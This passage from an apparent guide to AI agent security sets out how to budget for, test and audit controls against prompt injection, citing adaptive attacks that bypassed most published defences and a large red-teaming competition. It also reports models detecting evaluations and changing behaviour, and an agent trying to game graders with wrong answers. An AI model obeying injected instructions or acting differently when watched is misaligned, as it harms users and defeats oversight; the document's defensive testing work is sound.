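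If staff spent 30 seconds on each of 400 refunds a day, approval would take more than three hours. If they approved only the 40 largest, it would take 20 minutes and each decision would probably get more attention. Li and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation only above a certain level of risk and providing regular summaries of what the agent has done. The retailer would still need a daily limit on refunds issued without approval.

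### A budget example

Suppose a US manufacturer uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and make payments. The manufacturer expects two serious attacks a year. Each has a 20% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year (2 × 0.2 × $500,000).

The company is considering two controls. A filter costs $60,000 a year and cuts the success rate to 8%, leaving an expected loss of $80,000. A recipient restriction costs $15,000 a year and lets the agent pay only bank accounts that staff have approved. An attacker could still cause duplicate payments to real suppliers, which would take time and money to recover, but the loss from each successful attack falls to $50,000, leaving an expected loss of $20,000.

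The expected loss plus the cost of the controls would be $140,000 a year with the filter and $35,000 with the restriction. With both, the expected loss would be $8,000, but the total would be $83,000. Once the restriction is in place, adding the filter would cost $60,000 and reduce the expected loss by another $12,000.

These figures are invented, and a real company would know them only roughly. The next table shows the total yearly cost, including expected losses, if some of the assumptions are wrong:

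| Assumption | Neither control | Filter | Restriction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $200,000 | $140,000 | $35,000 | $83,000 |
| Attackers get their own accounts approved | $200,000 | $140,000 | $215,000 | $155,000 |
| Attackers adapt, so 18% still succeed against the filter | $200,000 | $240,000 | $35,000 | $93,000 |
| 20 attacks a year instead of two | $2,000,000 | $860,000 | $215,000 | $155,000 |

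The restriction fails completely in the second row. Criminals already pose as suppliers and tell companies that their bank details have changed. If staff approve the false account, the agent will pay it. But the restriction is cheaper than the filter unless attackers get around it in more than about 58% of successful attacks. The company could make this less likely by phoning the supplier on a known number before approving a change.

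The case for the filter is more sensitive to error, because the filter pays for itself only if it reduces the success rate below 14%. The company should therefore want good evidence that it performs as advertised against attackers who know about it. If there were more than ten attacks a year, adding the filter to a working restriction would also pay for itself.

The calculation leaves out some costs. If the restriction delayed urgent payments and the delays cost the company more than $105,000 a year, the filter would be cheaper. The average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. A small manufacturer that could not survive a $500,000 loss might sensibly choose an option that rules it out, even if another had a slightly lower average cost.

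The two controls may also address different harms. A restriction on payments would not help if the main danger were a hostile invoice making the agent reveal confidential prices to the sender. The company therefore needs to repeat the calculation for each serious threat, and a control that helps against several threats may be worth more than any single calculation shows.

### Choosing a universal minimum

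A control suits a universal minimum if nearly every organisation needs it, an inspector can check it, and it still works when the model changes. Even then, rule-writers can often require the control but let each organisation choose its settings.

| Required for every agent | Left to the organisation, according to risk |
|---|---|
| Its own login credentials, which staff can revoke | How soon the credentials expire |
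| No access beyond what its documented tasks need | Which tasks the agent should have |
| A log of its actions and a named person responsible for them | How much detail to keep and for how long |
| A tested way to switch it off | How quickly it must stop and who takes over its work |
| A fixed limit or human approval before serious, irreversible actions | The size of the limit and which actions need a person |

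Most of these also appear in the PCI Security Standards Council's AI principles, although the council offers them as guidance. They would apply alongside ordinary requirements such as prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication for administrators. The last row would require no work for the public question page, because that page cannot change anything. For the customer-record agent, it might mean limiting how many records the agent can edit in an hour and requiring a person to approve any deletion.

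Whether filters, CaMeL-style designs and strict sandboxes are worthwhile depends much more on the system. A filter may be worthwhile for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' emails, but not for one that reads only files written by trusted staff. A sandbox without network access suits a coding assistant but would stop an AI travel agent from searching for flights. RAND's higher security levels make sense only for organisations whose weights a capable attacker would want to steal. Requiring any of these controls everywhere would waste money on some systems and could divert it from permission limits that would protect them better.

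## Testing whether a mitigation works

The filter in the manufacturer's budget example pays for itself only if it cuts the success rate of attacks below 14%. The manufacturer can't establish that from the supplier's description or from a result on somebody else's system. It has to test the filter on its own system, and how far it can trust the result depends on the design of the test.

### Designing the test

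The retailer has a similar decision to make about a filter that would scan customers' emails for hostile instructions before its customer-record agent reads them. It should settle six things before it runs the test:

1. **The claim.** "The filter stops prompt injection" is too vague to test. "With the filter on, no more than 2% of a stranger's attempts can make the agent change another customer's record" could turn out to be false.
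2. **The attacker's goal and resources.** The goal here is to change someone else's record. The resources include how many emails the attacker can send, whether the attacker knows which filter the retailer uses, and what the attacker sees after a failed attempt.
3. **The system configuration.** The tester records the model and its version, its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, and the filter's settings, because a change to any of them could change the result.
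4. **A comparison without the control.** The tester repeats the test with the filter off and everything else the same.
5. **The measure of success.** An attack succeeds if the record in the database has changed. The agent's own account of what it did is not enough.
6. **The pass mark.** The retailer writes down beforehand which results it would accept. A team that has already promised a launch date can find reasons to accept almost anything afterwards.

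The attack success rate with a mitigation on means little without the rate with it off. If 3% of attacks succeed with a filter on, the filter may have stopped most of the others, or they may have failed regardless. VentureBeat reported that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged, and a reader needs a figure like that to judge what the safeguards add. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies the same idea to a study of 14 models by isolating one variable at a time.

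A test result applies to the configuration that was tested. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several of Google's Gemini models with safety classifiers and external defences switched off. That is a sensible way to study the models, but a customer can't use the results to judge a product that keeps those defences on.

### Three measures of a control

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that the control blocks or flags. The *loss of usefulness* is how much worse the system does its ordinary work with the control in place, measured, for example, by the drop in the share of tasks it completes.

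Suppose the retailer sends its agent 300 hostile emails and 1,000 genuine ones at each setting of the filter. Its pass marks are an attack success rate of at most 2%, a false-positive rate of at most 3% and a loss of usefulness of at most three percentage points. The results might be:

| Filter setting | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine emails blocked | Genuine requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
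| Off | 60 (20%) | None | 950 (95%) |
| Standard | 15 (5%) | 20 (2%) | 930 (93%) |
| Strict | 3 (1%) | 150 (15%) | 810 (81%) |

The strict setting stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and a supplier that reported only its results against attacks would advertise that setting. But it also blocks about one genuine customer in seven, while the standard setting lets through too many attacks. Neither setting passes, so the retailer would probably do better to limit what the agent can change.

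The last two measures overlap, but a control can do well on one and badly on the other. A sandbox raises no alarms, so it has no false positives in the usual sense, yet it can stop an agent from finishing its work. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in work by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended the CaMeL design to groups of agents. They recorded no successful attacks on one benchmark, but on another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards on each agent.

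An agent's usefulness is also worth measuring during an attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, compares how well agents do their tasks with and without hostile content. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, completed 65% of its tasks normally and 50% under attack, as judged by another language model. Only about 10% of the attacks achieved their goal, so some of the failed attacks probably still kept the model from completing its task.

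### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates protection

The easiest test is to replay a list of known attacks. This shows whether an old weakness has come back, but it overstates protection, because the developer may have built the control using the same list and a real attacker who fails will try something else. Adaptive testing accounts for this by letting the attacker know the defence and change the attack in response.

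#### NIST's 2025 evaluation

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel service, chat system and bank.

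The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using a random selection of the office tasks. When they tried these attacks on office tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%, which showed that the attacks did not work only on the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

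CAISI found that the benchmark's choice of attack goals mattered too. It added three serious goals that AgentDojo had lacked: running a malicious program, copying a user's data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. CAISI often got the agent to carry them out. A test without those goals would not have shown this, however many attacks it contained.

An average can also mislead when some goals are more serious than others. The average success rate across five goals was 57%, but one goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. CAISI points out that mass data theft can be a serious problem even at a low success rate, and that the malicious program was easy to trigger and very damaging. The retailer should therefore report a separate success rate for each goal and set a lower maximum for the most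 harmful ones.

#### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) applied adaptive testing to 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

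| Type of defence against prompt injection | Success rate with fixed attacks | Success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that emphasise the user's task (two defences) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| Separate detectors (four products) | Not comparable | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, against the detectors, let them see how confident the detector was. A 96% rate therefore means that a well-equipped attacker can nearly always get through, not that 96% of the hostile emails a retailer receives would work. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's own test methods. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors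 useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Automated tests can miss attacks that people find. In one comparison on a selected set of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Passing an automated adaptive test is better evidence that a mitigation works than passing a fixed list of attacks, but a person may still find a way in.

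These results influenced the debate over agent security the following spring. Respondents to NIST's request for information cited the success rates above 90%, and Wallsten and Oh Lam report that respondents explicitly rejected "the model will refuse" as a control.

### What 464 attackers found

In the largest public test of indirect prompt injection so far, people competed for a $40,000 prize pool by attacking AI models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

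Participants hid their instructions in emails, code files, web pages and similar content. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Participants saw the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause, but the organisers hid the name of the model they were attacking.

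Every model failed at least sometimes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. How safe those numbers look depends on what the reader counts:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 proven attacks, rerun after the competition | 2.5% | 45% |

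The figure in the last row is higher because every attack in it had already worked against at least one model. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

The headline rates also leave out attacks in which the agent did harm but its reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the concealment requirement. The excluded attacks would still matter to a retailer whose agent deleted an order, even if the agent's reply disclosed the deletion.

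Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attempt, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. That reasoning is fair about information, but a skilled attacker's success rate could still be well above the reported rates, which average over all participants, including beginners who failed. A small number of skilled participants accounted for much of the success. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the one model the researchers tested both ways was somewhat more resistant with it on.

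In the reruns, the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from one of the weakest models worked on Opus. A tester who develops attacks on a cheap, weak model and then tries them on a strong one will probably overestimate how safe the strong one is.

CAISI's own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, describes such competitions as a better way to measure how defences will hold up against real attackers, who tailor their methods to the target. It also notes that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Developers have since replaced most of the models involved, so the method is now more useful to a buyer than the ranking of models.

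### Results from later in 2026

Newer models resist attacks better in some tests. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model to that date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But failure rates still depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat and on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. A retailer that relied on the lower figure for an agent that reads email would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 75.

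*INFUSE*, published in October, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across the models it tested. The rate varied widely by type of task and reached about 49% in one security-related category, so models don't reliably take more care when the subject suggests danger. The average can't be compared directly with the competition's 3.2%, because the benchmark's designers chose its attacks, while the competition's average includes everything that 464 people tried.

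Test results also depend on the number of exchanges. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but an organisation can easily check whether longer conversations change the results on its own system by letting its testers reply to the agent.

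Developers don't yet publish results that buyers can compare. According to VentureBeat's survey of safety documents from the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave prompt injection results for four kinds of agent and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of agent, and Google published no results for its Gemini 3 models. In its comment to NIST, Anthropic argued that organisations in regulated industries need standard methods for testing prompt injection against their own uses before they can make informed decisions about the risk. Until such methods exist, a supplier's figure is mainly useful for choosing which products to test.

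### What a test result can establish

#### No successes in 300 attempts

If 300 attempts to bypass a mitigation all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When a test has no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

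Demonstrating very high reliability in this way takes many attempts. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that researchers at Princeton want agents in critical infrastructure to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. To show by sampling alone that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. To show that they are rarer than one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000.

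The uncertainty is wider when a few attacks succeed. The retailer's strict filter let through three of 300 attacks, or 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, which is above the pass mark of 2%. If the retailer wants to be confident that the true rate is no higher than 2%, it should apply the pass mark to the upper bound. To pass, it would then need nearly 400 attempts with only three successful attacks.

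These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a tester runs 30 different attacks ten times each and each attack gives the same result every time, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 30, and the upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. In the competition, for example, one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Counting the distinct types of attack and the people who devised them gives a better idea of how much a test covered.

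The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the test, however many attempts they make. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. By the quick calculation, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.05%. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working. He still advised against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

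#### Repeated attempts

A small chance of success adds up when an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Actual results usually rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts with strong attacks:

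| Attempts allowed | Predicted if every attempt were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

CAISI's 2025 test had the same pattern. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, but if the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded.

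A likely explanation is that the average combines easy cases with very hard ones. Suppose half of a system's scenarios have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or 43% overall. If every scenario had the average 1% chance, the figure would be 63%.

This is a reason to measure resistance to repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports the share of scenarios that resist a given number of adaptive attempts. Sixteen attacking AI agents, in teams of two, could together make up to 320 attempts on each scenario. An organisation can choose the number of attempts that suits its own system. If the retailer blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, resistance to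 five attempts is informative, as long as the attacker can't open more accounts.

#### Rare attacks and false alarms

The retailer's filter in the previous section produced mostly false alarms when one email in 1,000 was hostile. The share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. A million requests would include 100 hostile ones, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be correct.

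The same detector would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless requests, where 99% of its alarms would be correct. Testers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately, then calculate the share of correct alarms using a realistic estimate of how common attacks are.

If the detector flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, about half its alarms would be right. But the tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to have good evidence that the rate is that low. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what happens after an alarm. The retailer may be able to tolerate 100 false alarms for every real one if the system merely asks the customer to confirm a change, but not if it closes the customer's account.

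#### Several layers of defence

Suppose the retailer uses two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, then out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first filter and ten get past both, so the pair misses 1%.

If two suppliers trained their filters on the same public examples, and each filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, both may miss the same 100, in which case the second adds nothing. The tester can find out by sending the second filter only the attacks that beat the first. If it misses 60 of those 100, the pair misses 6% of all the attacks, even though the second filter alone misses 10%.

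An adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past every layer at once, which makes the layers more likely to fail on the same text. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every detector they tested, even when they combined several. The retailer therefore needs to test all the layers together against an adaptive attacker, rather than multiply the suppliers' figures.

Layers that work in different ways are more likely to fail separately. Persuasive wording can get past two filters, but it won't change the permissions on a database. These layers can still share a weakness. If one administrator account controls the filters and the database permissions, someone who steals its password can switch off both.

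### Testing a permission limit

Testing a permission limit is much closer to testing ordinary software. Suppose the retailer has set its database so that the agent can change only the record of the customer whose email it is handling. The claim is now about the database, so the tester can leave the model out of it. A useful test has five parts:

- List every permission that the agent's account holds, including any it inherits from a group, and compare the list with what the retailer approved.
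- Log in as the agent and try each forbidden action directly, such as opening another customer's record, exporting the customer list or changing a price.
- Try the edges of each limit. For a £50 cap on refunds, that would include £50.01, a negative amount, a different currency and two requests at the same moment.
- Look for other routes to the same result, such as a second agent with wider access or a shared folder that another program acts on.
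- Check that the agent can still do what it is supposed to do, since an account with no access at all would pass every other part.

One refusal by the database is stronger evidence than one refusal by a model, because the database applies a written rule and should refuse the same request every time while its settings stay the same. The list of actions is also finite. If the agent's account could call 40 functions and should have access to only six, the tester can try all 34 forbidden ones in an afternoon. No tester can try every way of wording a hostile email. This difference supports Li and colleagues' case for fixed checks outside the model.

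The retailer now knows that one email should not be able to alter 400,000 records, but the test can miss a fault in the database software or a route that nobody thought of. In Anthropic's comment, for example, an agent sent a message by editing a calendar invitation. The test also doesn't cover harm the agent can do within its permissions. If the agent may change the delivery address of the customer it is dealing with, a fraudster who poses as that customer may still redirect a parcel. To measure that risk, the retailer needs to test attacks on the whole system.

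A single settings change can also undo the limit. The direct checks take little enough effort that the retailer can run them automatically after every change, which would be much harder with a competition or an adaptive test.

### Tests that give the wrong answer

#### Leaked test cases

A developer who has seen the test can tune a control to pass it, as could happen with the question bank in China's standard. A model can also be trained on the test by accident, when the test cases are on the public web and end up in its training data. Such copies can be hard to remove. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, acknowledges that its method for finding near-duplicates in training data doesn't assess meaning, so it can miss paraphrases and translations.

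Testers can protect themselves by keeping some cases private and writing new ones for each test. Dziemian and colleagues published the software from their competition but kept most of the successful attacks private. They released 95 that had worked only on open models, and offered to run the full set for researchers on request. They also gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. This is good for security, but later models may do better on those attacks than on new ones as a result.

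#### Weak attackers

A control can pass a test because the testers were inexperienced or had too little time. Having the same testers attack the system without the control helps to detect this. If they can't break the undefended system either, their failure to break the defended one is almost no evidence that the control works. It also helps to record how long they had, how many attempts they made, what they knew about the defence and whether they changed their approach after failing. Without these details, a buyer who reads "no successful attacks" can't tell whether the defence was strong or the test was weak.

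#### Unreliable graders

Large tests often use a language model to decide which attacks succeeded, and the model makes mistakes. When successes are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the result. Suppose five of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader counts all five but also wrongly counts 2% of the failures. It would report about 25 successes, five times the true number. A grader that missed successes would make the system look safer than it is.

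*INFUSE* graded the same attacks with a language model, which counted 19.6% as successful, and with a rule-based check, which counted 15.4%. The gap between graders was larger for ordinary tasks. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was not under attack, the language model judged 65% of its tasks complete, while automatic tests passed only 30%. A buyer who compared one product's score from a language model with another's from automatic tests might choose the worse product.

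Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because attackers can fool an automated grader as well as the system under test. A smaller organisation could have people check every reported success and a random sample of the failures. Reflection tested its graders before using them to train Beam. It required a known correct solution to get full marks in five out of five runs, and a script that did nothing to get zero in all five. It then had an AI agent try to get full marks with wrong answers, and threw out the tasks where the agent succeeded. The retailer could test its grader in a similar way by changing a customer's record by hand to see whether the grader notices, then changing nothing to see whether it makes a false report.

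#### A test system unlike the real one

The tested system may lack the memory, tools or data that the real one has. Testing a copy of the retailer's agent with an empty mailbox and three fictional customer records would miss any attack that depends on a saved note or a connection to another agent. The supplier may also have updated the model without notice since the test.

A more recent problem is that models can sometimes tell they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.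 The audits did not test prompt injection, where the figure may differ. But if a model takes more care when it suspects a test, its attack success rate would be lower in the laboratory than in use.

The retailer can reduce both problems by testing a full copy of its real system, with realistic but invented customer records, and by mixing hostile emails into a normal day's traffic. The copy needs to be isolated from real networks, because a realistic test with real network access can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, as happened in the breaches EFF described.

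## Auditing the evidence, accepting remaining risk and retesting

A test shows how a control performed on one system over a few days. An insurer or inspector who reads the results six months later also needs to know whether the control kept running and whether the system has changed since the testers attacked it.

### Three questions about one control

Suppose the retailer's email filter passed an adaptive test in April, and an assessor arrives in October. The assessor has to establish whether the filter exists, whether it operated throughout the six months, and whether it reduced the risk. Establishing one of these doesn't establish the next, because an engineer may have switched the filter off for all of August, and a filter that scanned every email may still have missed every skilled attacker.

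NIST's guide to assessing controls, SP 800-53A, covers similar ground. NIST (2022) describes its purpose as verifying that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. Assessors can examine documents, settings and records, interview the people involved, or test the control. NIST defines a test as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with what the assessor expected. All three methods can help with each question:

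| Question | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the filter exist? | Compare its settings with the approved ones | Ask who can change them | Send one known hostile email and see whether the filter flags it |
| Did it operate throughout? | Look for days without scans in the logs | Ask what staff do when it fails | Send the same email on unannounced dates during the period |
| Did it reduce the risk? | Read the April results and check which configuration they cover | Ask the testers what they tried and for how long | Run adaptive attacks with the filter on and off |

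A report could describe a filter as "tested" after either the top test, which takes a minute, or the bottom one, which may take weeks. NIST therefore grades an assessment's depth (how rigorous and detailed the work is) and coverage (how many mechanisms, activities and people it includes) as basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the current edition, describes its procedures as a starting point that assessors can tailor, so anyone relying on an assessment should ask for both grades.

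### SOC 2 reports

Companies that buy software or cloud services often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months.

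Type 2 is much better evidence on the second question, though auditors often check a sample of days instead of every day. Suppose the filter's supplier gets a Type 2 report for the 183 days from April to September, and the filter was off on five of them. If the auditor checks 25 days chosen at random, there is about a 48% chance that the sample misses all five.

"Operated effectively" also means only that the auditor found the control worked as the supplier described it and met the chosen criteria. If the description promises only that the filter scans all incoming email, a clean report may not show how many hostile emails it catches. The retailer should read the dates, the list of systems covered, the failures the auditor found and the controls the supplier expects customers to run themselves.

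### What a certificate attests

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which activities to include, assesses their risks and their effects on people, chooses controls, and justifies leaving out any that the standard lists. It also has to audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body then reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

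The certificate confirms that the organisation has a working process for managing AI within the stated scope. The auditor doesn't have to attack any systems. The retailer could satisfy the standard with a sound testing procedure and records showing that staff followed it, even if the test results were poor and management accepted them.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between management systems, which deal with broad processes, and assessment of the AI system itself. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European standards report, places management-system certification, testing and product certification under separate standards. A buyer who wants to know how an agent responds to hostile email needs an assessment of the agent itself, or has to run its own tests.

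Conformity with EN 304 223 is closer to a statement about a particular system. ETSI describes a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, wired-gov, a site that carries UK government announcements, reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. A company that is offered an assessment under TS 104 216 should therefore ask which version the assessor is using and whether that version is final.

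Whatever the final method, it can only establish conformity with EN 304 223. An assessor would have to determine which of the standard's roles the company holds, then look for evidence that it meets each "shall" that applies. Some of these provisions require more than paperwork. For example, companies have to test their incident plans, and if they rely on human oversight to reduce a risk, they have to verify the technical measures that support it. But the standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so a conforming agent might resist 99% of adaptive attacks or only 50%. The assessment is still useful, because a company that has done this work has probably found some weaknesses that an unassessed company would have missed.

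### Proof under prescriptive and risk-based rules

The type of rule determines who has to answer the third question. Compare the 180-day logging rule from the first section with a rule that lets each firm decide what to record in proportion to its risk:

| Question | Keep logs for 180 days | Decide what to record according to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | Logging is on for every event the rule names | The firm has a written assessment, and its logging matches it |
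| Did it operate throughout? | The logs go back 180 days without gaps | The logs have no gaps, and staff reviewed the assessment when something changed |
| Did it reduce the risk? | The firm doesn't have to show this | The firm shows that its logs are good enough, for example by investigating a staged incident |

Under the prescriptive rule, the regulator decided in advance that 180 days of logs would help firms investigate incidents. If the regulator was wrong, every firm can pass and still be unable to investigate one. The risk-based rule requires each firm to produce its own evidence, and the assessor has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

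A risk-based assessment also has to cover the reasoning that links the risk to the control. The retailer might have excellent evidence that its filter works against hostile emails, but if the greater danger is a compromised add-on, the filter is the wrong control. The assessor therefore needs the list of threats the retailer considered and the reasons for their ranking, as well as the test results.

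### Who checks the work

Companies usually pay their own assessors and can hire different ones next year, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. An internal assessor may report to the manager whose project they are reviewing. The assessor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the retailer can reduce the problem further by letting the assessor choose the sample dates, giving them direct access to the logs, and sending the findings to someone outside the project.

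DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, explains in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The retailer could divide the work in the same way, with the board overseeing the risk, the head of customer service owning it, the security team monitoring it, and an internal auditor or outside firm providing assurance. The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which matters because an owner who can't pay for a test has little control over the risk.

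An independent assessor may still lack the skill to judge AI security tests. One who knows only office software can confirm that the filter was on but may not notice that the testers tried the same attack 300 times. In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government was still exploring how it could support a high-quality market for outside assessors. Until such a market exists, a buyer should ask who carried out the tests and what AI systems they have attacked before.

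### Automating the evidence

ETSI argued in January 2026 that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems, because updates, retraining and new data change them. Under its method for continuous auditing, an organisation defines a measure and a threshold for each requirement. Software then collects the evidence and updates the system's conformity status, which the organisation or an outside body can revoke. One of ETSI's worked examples covers personal data leaks from a support-ticket assistant. The EU AI Act doesn't mandate this method, but ETSI expects future standards to require continuous assessment.

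Continuous checks would fix the sampling problem in the SOC 2 example, since software can detect that a filter has been off for an hour. They are less suited to the third question, because software can replay old attacks every night but a passing score still has the weakness of any fixed list. Paying a group of skilled attackers to repeat their work every night would be too expensive.

Healey and Pearl (2026) argue that AI reduces the cost of complying with overlapping rules in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, published in November by the legal and security site Lawfare. They call this cost the "harmonization tax" and blame it on rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. They expect AI to help most with duplicative and burdensome rules, and they think most of the savings don't require the most advanced agents.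 They still want regulators to write better rules but consider harmonisation less urgent than before.

This is plausible for evidence that several rules require in different formats. Suppose the retailer spends 30 hours preparing the same access records for each of four rules. If AI could prepare all four sets from one collection of records, and staff spent ten hours checking each, the work would fall from 120 hours to 40. The adaptive test that one of the rules requires would take as long as before.

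If one rule requires the retailer to keep certain logs for 180 days and another requires it to delete them after 30, AI can find the conflict, but a regulator has to resolve it. A detailed risk assessment used to be some evidence that a skilled person had spent time on the problem, but a language model can now write one with almost no information about the system, including a confident statement that the filter ran every day. Assessors working under management-based rules will probably need to rely less on the quality of the prose and more on original records and tests. The retailer can help by linking each statement in its assessment to the log or result that supports it.

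### Recording an accepted risk

Some risk will remain after this work, and somebody has to decide whether the retailer can accept it. For example, a fraudster could pose as a customer and ask the customer-record agent to redirect a parcel. The limit on the agent's database permissions can't prevent this. The agent's instructions require it to check the customer's identity first, but it sometimes skips the check when it receives a persuasive email.

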